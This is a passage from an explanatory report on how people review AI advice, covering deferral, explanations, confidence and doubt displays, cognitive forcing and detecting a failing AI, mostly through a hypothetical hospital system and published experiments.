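Most research on learning to defer assumes that people will answer a referred case as they would any other. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI model filtered out the pictures without animals and referred those it was unsure about. Referring 1% of the pictures would have cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most three.

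Bondi and colleagues showed each of 198 people 80 of the referred pictures, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Each picture came with a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both or neither. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with neither and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture.

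Showing the prediction made people less accurate on average. When the model was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they scored 41.9%, worse than guessing. The pictures that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too, so people were least sure of themselves when its prediction was most likely to mislead them. This is a good reason to hide the AI's answer on referred cases, at least until the reviewer has given their own.

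These results look less encouraging under the cost rule. The model would have been right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. When participants didn't see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which works out at roughly 60% across all the deferred pictures. With the error cost of 100 and review cost of 4 used above, a gain of two percentage points would save about 2 per picture, less than the cost of the review. The participants were members of the public, and experts might do better. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific findings will hold for other tasks and levels of expertise.

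They also told people that the AI had deferred, but not why. A reason such as "no recent kidney test" would show a doctor where to look, which seems likely to help, but it could also draw attention away from a different mistake in the same plan. A hospital could test this by randomising which referrals come with a reason.

Referral can also change people's accuracy through the mix of cases it sends them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that referral methods send people a disproportionate number of whichever type of case was rare in training. In a test on chest X-rays, three methods set to refer about 10% of cases referred between 38% and 48% of the images that showed a collapsed lung. Such images made up 3% of the training data. This may be what a hospital wants, since models often do badly on rare conditions, but it can give reviewers a long run of similar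 cases.

To test how such a run affects people, the researchers asked 226 participants to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth, using pictures that a referral method had passed on. Half the galaxies were smooth for one group, and 90% were of one type for each of the other two. People did worse on whichever type was more common. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were.

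Airport security screeners show the opposite pattern and tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues think that people who had given the same answer many times began to doubt it and switched when they shouldn't have. In the lopsided groups, switches were more often wrong after longer runs of identical answers. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants received no feedback and no warning about the mix. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that referred cases may be mostly of one type, which would take almost no effort, but they haven't tested this.

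Workload also affects the reviewer's error rate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses figures from a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists found in mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. In simulations with this decline, a referral method that allowed for fatigue outperformed methods that treated the expert's skill as constant. The radiologists in the study did not work with the referral system.

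Under the cost rule, if the reviewer's error rate rises by 12 percentage points, the threshold falls by the same amount, from 86% to 74%. A tired doctor should therefore receive fewer cases. But if no one else is available, a patient whose plan has 80% confidence would get a review in the morning but not in the late afternoon. A hospital that finds this unacceptable will have to pay for a second doctor or shorter sessions, and can include that expense in the cost of a review.

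## Showing explanations and uncertainty

When DocBot sends a plan to a doctor, the screen can also show reasons for the plan or a measure of the system's confidence in it. Designers often add these so that reviewers will accept more of the right plans and fewer of the wrong ones. In several experiments, however, people who saw reasons accepted more right answers and also more wrong ones.

### What a screen can show

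The table lists the main options, with invented examples.

| Display | Example | How it should expose a wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights | "Fever" and "age 71" shaded in the patient's record | The doctor sees that the model relied on something irrelevant |
| Similar cases | Three past patients and their treatments | The doctor sees that this patient differs in a way that matters |
| Written reasons | "Chosen because the infection is in the lungs" | The doctor spots a false premise or a bad inference |
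| Sources | A link to the guideline or laboratory report | The doctor finds that the source doesn't support the plan |
| Numerical confidence | "Right 7 times out of 10 on patients like this" | The doctor looks harder when the number is low |
| Verbal doubt | "I'm not sure, but..." | The doctor looks harder, without having to interpret a number |

Showing the AI's confidence or doubt can help the doctor decide how carefully to check a plan, but not which part to check. The other displays give the doctor something to examine, but they are useful only if the doctor can use them to determine whether the plan is right.

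### Numerical confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. This figure was well calibrated, and the cases were evenly divided among five confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

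People chose the AI's answer much more often when they could see that its confidence was above 80%, whereas people who weren't shown its confidence chose its answer about equally often at every level. Seeing the confidence level had this effect even when people had to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the AI's prediction. It made their trust more appropriate, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

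As with referral, leaving a case to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of its confidence. The cases where the AI had low confidence were indeed hard, but they were hard for people too.

A confidence figure should be more useful to a reviewer who knows something the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation in some groups by hiding marital status from the model and telling participants that they had this extra fact. The extra fact made no significant difference, perhaps because the model's accuracy only fell from 84% to 83% without it. A doctor who can examine the patient has a much bigger advantage over a model than these participants had.

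### Explanations that raise acceptance

The same researchers also tested replacing the confidence figure with coloured bars that showed how much each fact had pushed the model's prediction towards a high or low income. This explanation had no visible effect on when people trusted the AI, but only nine people saw it, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger test, with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because earlier studies had often used an AI so much more accurate than people that anything that made them follow it looked helpful. They also set the bonuses for the review tasks so that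 copying the AI would not earn one.

One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and one or two sentences of argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights for that answer scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks.

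On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference not visible in the averages. The logic explanations show how this can happen. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, in the same style whether the option was right or wrong. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

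Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by also showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly; a person can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw hand-picked explanations of this kind rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital that asks its doctors which display they prefer could therefore end up with one that is no better for patients.

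The features an explanation highlights can also change how much advice people accept without making them better at judging it. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed one of their earlier experiments, in which some explanations highlighted task-relevant features and others highlighted gender-related ones. The AI was 57% accurate. The acceptance rates below are calculated from their figures.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
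|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67% | 50% |
| Task-relevant features | 66% | 55% |
| Gender-related features | 63% | 48% |

When highlights looked sensible, people accepted wrong advice from the AI more often, but not right advice. Highlights that hinted at prejudice made people more sceptical of all the advice, whether right or wrong. Neither kind of highlight helped people distinguish right advice from wrong advice.

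Explanations can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. Research by He found that explanations by analogy, and an interface that let people question the system in conversation, may create an illusion of understanding that leads to overreliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw its explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was correct about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done far better by copying its answers. Judging by its statistics, the study had only about 27 participants.

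### Making a check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier explanations had failed because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this by asking participants which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the mistake.

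In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route made no difference to overreliance on small mazes, which people could solve at a glance. On the largest, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance. Later experiments changed the effort and the reward:

- Written directions ("left, up, right...") were harder to follow than a drawn route, and people who got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation.
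- When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the wrong answers was accepted, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simplified version of the argument measures everything in seconds of effort. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, s the cost of solving the task alone, v the cost of checking the AI's answer and L the cost of a wrong final answer. Assume that checking and solving always work, and that a person who finds an error then solves the task. The expected costs are:

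- accept without checking: qL
- solve the task alone: s
- check the answer first: v + qs

Checking is the best option only if v < (1 − q)s, which makes it better than solving, and v < q(L − s), which makes it better than accepting without checking.

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, solving the task without it takes 60 seconds, and an error is as bad as 200 seconds of work (all invented figures). Accepting the AI's answer loses the equivalent of 40 seconds on average, so a person with no explanation will accept. If an explanation allows a 10-second check, checking takes 22 seconds on average, because the person also spends 60 seconds solving the task in the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong. Checking is then the best choice. If the check takes 35 seconds, the average rises to 47 seconds, and the person will do better to accept, even though checking is much quicker than solving.

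The second condition gets harder to meet as AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the expected loss from accepting its answer is equivalent to 2 seconds, and a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.4 seconds. If an error is ten times as serious, the check can take up to 19.4 seconds. The designer of a very accurate system therefore can't assume that reviewers will use an explanation just because it saves them work, since they also need a reason to look at it.

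Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further and argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They compare the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The format of the explanation matters less than the question. If someone asks where Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to verify the answer. Highlighting the most enthusiastic sentence in a film review doesn't let a person verify that the reviewer liked the film, because the next paragraph may be harshly critical.

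Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if its explanations let people verify its answers. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but a person who is 80% accurate alone can always tell when the AI is right. If the person accepts those answers and solves the rest alone, their accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw no explanation. The split is clean but calls for some caution, because only five results involved explanations that allowed verification, and Fok and Weld decided which ones did after the outcomes were known.

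### Doubt and sources in language models

A language model can express doubt in its answer, but the wording may misstate how reliable the answer is, and readers may misinterpret even accurate wording. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which models were often overconfident and their phrases for confidence and doubt didn't match their accuracy.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

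| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" have similar dictionary meanings, but they were 32 percentage points apart. The percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact gap is unreliable. Still, a developer who wants a phrase to stand for 70% confidence should test it on users first.

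Kim and colleagues studied how people respond to an AI's expressions of doubt when they can also look things up. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers with linked sources from a fictional AI search engine, and everyone could consult any other source. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers included an expression of doubt, regardless of whether they were right.

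When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately than people who saw no doubt. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. According to a further analysis, accuracy improved because people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

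The gain is surprising because the doubt was unrelated to which answers were wrong. If people had only become less willing to agree, they would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Most likely, the doubt prompted some of them to check the answers elsewhere. With a system that is right 90% of the time, doubt expressed at random would apply to nine right answers for every wrong one, and the benefit could easily disappear. Doubt would then have to match the model's real errors to be worth the reviewers' time.

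Sources let readers check an answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a 2025 pilot study in which six people answered trivia questions with a chatbot that gave a source for each answer. Some sources supported the answer and others were unrelated to it. People opened the source 30% of the time when the chatbot expressed no doubt and 70% of the time when it did. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those it didn't.

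This suggests that doubt and sources work well together, since doubt gives people a reason to check and sources make checking easy. But the numbers are questionable. The reported averages imply that when people hadn't opened the source, they accepted nearly every answer if the source was unrelated but only about 62% if it supported the answer, even though they had no obvious way to tell which was which. Sohn and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and a study of six people can't establish the size of the effect.

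Citing sources may do harm when readers don't open them, because readers can take the presence of a citation as proof. Sohn and colleagues cite 2025 research in which even irrelevant citations raised trust. Readers who do open a source learn only whether it supports the answer. If DocBot accurately quotes an outdated guideline, the source will support the plan even though the plan is wrong.

Some language models also display the reasoning that led to an answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether a person can use an explanation to check the answer matters more than whether it faithfully describes how the system reached it. By that standard, a clear proof written afterward could help a reviewer more than a faithful but rambling record of the model's reasoning. Faithfulness matters more to a developer, who wants to know whether the same reasoning will fail on other cases.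 Long explanations are a problem for both reviewers and developers. A doctor, for example, could spend more time reading pages of reasoning than writing a new plan.

### Results that do not fit the verification account

The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that only verification matters. Highlighted words can't prove that a review is fake, yet they led people to accept more correct advice without significantly increasing their acceptance of wrong advice. Advice with highlights raised people's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, whereas plain advice slightly lowered it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that explanations can teach people something. For example, a child who mistakes a tiny dog for a rat can learn that dogs can be that small when shown its face. A highlight might likewise draw a person's attention to evidence they had missed.

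Fok and Weld could reply that these people still did not perform significantly better than they did unaided, so the result doesn't contradict their rule. That is fair, but whether a result counts as a success depends on the standard used. Schemmer and colleagues list an experiment by Wang and Yin as evidence that highlights can improve reliance, while Fok and Weld list it as a failure because people working with the AI didn't outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Fok and Weld's account may correctly predict large successes but miss smaller improvements.

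Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews are another awkward case. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlighting the evidence for its answer raised people's accuracy by about 5%, whereas on beer reviews it lowered accuracy. People found most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on it less.

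Vasconcelos and colleagues' own results for medium-sized mazes also contradicted their prediction. The drawn route should have made these mazes easier to check, but it didn't measurably reduce overreliance. The team suggests that the mazes weren't hard enough for the reduced effort to matter. That may be true, but a theory doesn't predict much if any failure can be explained this way. To test it properly, researchers would have to time people solving and checking each task beforehand, and then predict which explanations will reduce overreliance.

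Kim and colleagues' result fits the broader cost-benefit argument but not the narrower claim about verification. When an AI says "I'm not sure", readers raise their estimate of q, the chance that the AI is wrong, so checking seems more worthwhile even though the answer is no easier to check. A bonus has a similar effect by raising L. The effort needed to verify an answer is probably the best single guide to whether an explanation will help, but people may skip even an easy check if they see no reason to make it.

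### Choosing between two displays

Suppose BetterTogether is considering two displays for DocBot's antibiotic plans. Both show the drug and dose.

Display A adds "91% confident" and shades the parts of the record that most influenced the model. Display B lists the three facts the plan depends on: the patient's allergies, the latest kidney result and the bacteria the laboratory found. Each has a date and a link to the original entry.

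On the verification account, B should work better because a doctor can compare "no penicillin allergy" with the allergy record in a few seconds. Shading that phrase shows only that the model used it, and the 91% is the same whether or not the phrase is true. But B can't reveal an error of judgement, in which all three facts are correct and DocBot still picks the wrong drug. Finding that the facts are correct may even reassure the doctor that the drug is right.

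The hospital therefore tests both displays on 1,000 plans, of which 900 are right. Of the 100 wrong plans, 70 rest on a wrong fact and 30 on bad judgement. The figures are invented, and in this example every override of a wrong plan produces a right one.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts caught | 21 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Bad judgements caught | 9 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Right plans spoiled | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
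| Final plans right | 912 | 941 |
| Time per plan | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |

Display B leads to 29 more right plans and takes about eight more hours of doctors' time, or roughly 17 minutes per additional right plan. For serious infections, the hospital would probably consider that worthwhile.

The choice depends on the kinds of mistakes DocBot makes. At these catch rates, B finds more errors than A as long as at least 29 of every 100 errors are factual. If the developers fix the data feeds and that number falls to 10, A would catch 30 of every 100 errors and B would catch 17. The hospital should choose B now and repeat the comparison after any update that changes the mix of errors. It can still use the confidence score to decide which plans a doctor sees, without showing the score to doctors.

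## Asking for a human judgement before showing the AI's

Both displays that BetterTogether compared show the doctor DocBot's plan before the doctor has decided anything. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information and adjust too little from it. A doctor who sees a proposed dose of 10 mg may consider 8 or 12 mg but never think of 2 mg.

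In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues suspect that anchoring affects Catalan prison officials, who use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The officials see its assessment first, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. High agreement could have other causes, such as workload. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Pathology experts made estimates alone and again with AI advice. The advice pulled their second estimates towards its own, more strongly under time pressure, though the experts gave slightly more weight to their first estimates than to the advice.

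### Forms of cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes a person think before accepting the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought it to AI advice. They argue that people seldom weigh each suggestion and its explanation, because that takes effort. Instead, people form a general rule, such as "it's usually right", and apply it to every case. They tested three ways of interrupting this habit:

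- Answer first: the person records an answer, sees the AI's, and may then change their own.
- Delay: the AI's answer appears after 30 seconds, by which time the person may have a guess to compare it with.
- On request: the person sees the AI's answer only after clicking a button. People sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them, so they may consider it more carefully if they have asked for it.

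The last is the mildest, since people can still click immediately. Designers can also show only part of the AI's solution. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which this reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but by less than showing the whole solution did.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no better overall

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

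| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy a lot, and forcing recovered a little under half of the loss. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly from one another. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse with forcing when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals when they saw the AI's answer at once and 67% with forcing. This five-point loss on three quarters of the meals nearly cancels the 19-point gain on the rest. Every group also did worse than the AI would have done alone.

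People found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also gave slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, though, people did best on the AI's mistakes when they used the designs they trusted and liked least.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited from forcing, by dividing participants according to their "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the second drop was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient much more often with forcing (high scorers went from 8% to 29%, low scorers from 9% to 26%). The benefit was less equal on the full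 task, which included choosing the best replacement. High scorers went from 2% to 11% on the AI's mistakes, and low scorers only from 3% to 6%.

They suggest that stricter forcing might suit people who get less enjoyment from thinking, since forcing did not make those participants like the system less. However, *AI Watchdog* cites a later experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

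### When the first answer does not last

Recording an answer first protects a decision only if the person keeps that answer when it is right. Agudo and colleagues had 150 people judge the guilt of three fictional defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system also rated each defendant's guilt, and its third rating contradicted the witnesses. One group gave their judgement before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's first.

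In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of participants who had not yet seen it judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. This is strong evidence that a wrong rating distorts later judgement. When the first group then saw the rating and could revise their verdicts, the share who were right fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the equivalent step. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt.

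Withholding the AI's rating also lowered accuracy in the other two cases, where the rating was right. Of the people who saw it before judging, 63.2% were correct in both, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it.

An organisation that asks for a person's judgement before showing the AI's should keep that first answer on file, because it may be the best judgement anyone made and could otherwise be lost. If a doctor prescribes one drug and then switches after seeing the AI's suggestion, the software could ask for a reason or send the case to a colleague.

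### Two-step review of student records

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that asking people for their own answer first could even make matters worse. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted which students would drop out, using grades, debts and family background. Of the 298 people who finished, about half saw the AI's prediction immediately. The rest made their own prediction first. Half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. The AI was wrong on four of the 15 students.

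People who answered first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions, with or without explanations, and their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8, or roughly ten seconds more per student. Their first answers were 67% accurate. Final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as the AI's.

Spillner and colleagues had expected that any lack of effort in an online study would make participants who answered first less likely to adopt the AI's view, since they could simply keep their first answer. Instead, those who had already worked through the data seemed more open to the AI's view. Explanations were associated with higher reported trust when people answered first and lower reported trust when they did not, so a hospital should test its explanations in the workflow it plans to use.

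Spillner and colleagues cite two other comparisons that favoured the two-step method. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, answering first made people more accurate. Spillner and colleagues suggest that this gain may have come from people agreeing more with an AI that was better than they were, as in some studies of explanations.

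### Heart sounds and a failing AI

None of these experiments tested what happens when a system that used to work well breaks down, which is when a hospital most needs its doctors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors.

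Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half the sounds in each block were abnormal, and the researchers had checked in a pilot study that the blocks were about equally difficult. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

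Half the participants saw the AI's advice before hearing the sound. The others first classified the sound and rated their confidence. They then saw the advice and could listen again before giving a final answer. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every fifth sound.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, people were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided answers that some of them gave first.

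Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that answering before seeing the AI's advice would help. In the last block, people who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time, and those who answered first were right 52% of the time. All the advice in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the groups accepted 35% and 48% of the advice respectively. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. The gap in the last block is less certain on its own, because the reported averages and spreads imply that chance would produce one that large about 9% of the time. Even so, the result makes a benefit from answering first unlikely.

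Only six of the 48 participants, three from each group, mentioned the declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. By the third block, the doctors who answered first had become less confident in their first answers, although the accuracy of those answers had not declined. Their trust in the AI did not fall comparably until the fourth block.

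The experiment compressed a breakdown into 40 recordings, always in the same order, and gave participants little other information about the patient. A real fault might be subtler and develop over months while the doctor was busy with other work, which would probably make it harder to notice.

### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning takes much less effort than a second step. Peters and Scharlau tested an instruction to stay cautious, which also told people that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans and that human intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones.

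The warned group accepted 44.2% of wrong advice and 85.1% of right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the group given a neutral instruction. Because about four in five pieces of advice were right, the harm from rejecting more right advice slightly outweighed the benefit of rejecting more wrong advice. The net result was about two extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions, which is close to no effect. Results varied among the study's four experiments, and only one showed a benefit.

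Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to chatbot disclaimers that the output may be wrong. They cite one study in which a disclaimer before the conversation made no difference and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance. Timing may therefore matter, because people can forget a warning before they encounter an error.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that a warning can have a delayed benefit. When a simulated system gave wrong recommendations on one type of picture, warned participants misclassified 32% of those pictures and unwarned participants 35%, compared with 4% for people without AI. In a second phase, the error rates on that type were 15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned ones. The warning hardly protected people from the bad advice, but it seems to have limited how much of the AI's bias they adopted.

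### Letting the AI comment on finished work

In all of these experiments, the person had to do an extra task or read an extra message. If the person does the job as usual and the AI then comments on it, the extra task is unnecessary because the finished work already shows the person's initial judgement.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a tool of this kind, AI Consult, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients without a physician, typed their notes into the clinic's usual software. A language model, GPT-4o, read the notes in the background. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, with advice the officer could use or ignore. The comments could arrive in time to change the consultation. NPR's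 *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led the officer to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures. One of the researchers told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

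The quality of documented care improved. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better medicine, since the tool prompted officers to fill gaps in their notes. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost four cents per patient.

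Overreliance does not seem to have been the main problem. The panel rated 918 of the 1,000 red alerts it examined as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel judged their decision about the advice unjustified in 716. An officer who has already finished a plan may be reluctant to reopen it, which is the opposite problem to anchoring on the AI's advice.

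The comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't show whether having the AI comment afterwards works better than showing its plan first. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. The arrangement saves no labour, since the clinician still does all the work, and a clinician who expects the software to catch mistakes might take less care. For work that people already do competently, it looks like a good starting point, because it took almost no extra time and the panel found few unsafe alerts.

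### Why the results differ

Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. In the food experiment, people working alone were right on 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, choosing from about ten ingredients. They could see the rice or bread that the AI had missed, so a moment's thought was enough to catch the mistake. People judging a faint heart murmur or a student's future have no evidence that clear. Answering first shows them that they disagree with the AI but gives them no new way to find out who is right.

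They must then fall back on what they believe about the AI's accuracy. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the doctor is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

This is above one half whenever a is greater than h. The table gives the results for an imaginary doctor who is right 80% of the time.

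| AI's accuracy | How often they disagree | Chance the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 22% | 86% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% |

A doctor who believes the stated figure of 96% has good reason to defer to the AI, and cognitive forcing does not correct that figure when it is out of date. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that cognitive forcing led their participants to question themselves instead of the AI. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who knew that a program was right only 68% of the time seldom changed their first predictions after seeing its answer.

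Self-doubt would make this worse. People who answer first repeatedly see the AI contradict them, while people who see the AI's answer first may never notice a disagreement. Across 206 disagreements analysed in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean no link). If repeated contradiction lowers people's confidence, answering first protects them less the longer the AI malfunctions. This fits the heart-sound results, but Schlicker and colleagues call their own interpretation tentative.

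Feedback would let people work out whether to doubt their own judgement or the AI's. Spillner and colleagues deliberately withheld it until the end, and the heart-sound procedure had no step that revealed the right diagnosis. However, the food experiment's published procedure has no such step either, so missing feedback can't explain why forcing helped there. Feedback may matter most when a system's reliability changes, because a few confirmed diagnoses would soon show that an AI was always wrong.

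Even without feedback, a rise in disagreements can reveal that an AI is failing. In the second column of the table, they increase from about two in ten cases to eight in ten as the imaginary AI fails. A doctor may put this down to a bad day, but software that compares every doctor's first answers with the AI's could raise an alarm within a few dozen cases. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions themselves instead of leaving this to physicians under time pressure. Independent first answers would give them data for this, which they would not have if doctors only confirmed or changed the AI's proposals.

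### When a first answer is worth the time

Asking for a first answer on every case is hard to justify when the system is accurate. In the food experiment, forcing led to about 19 more right answers per 100 wrong suggestions and five fewer per 100 right ones. If those rates applied to 1,000 of DocBot's plans, 900 of them right, doctors would correct 19 more of the wrong plans and spoil 45 more of the right ones. At these rates, forcing creates more errors than it prevents once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 79%. The experiment tested online volunteers judging lunches, so the hospital would have to measure the rates for its own doctors, but the same trade-off will arise.

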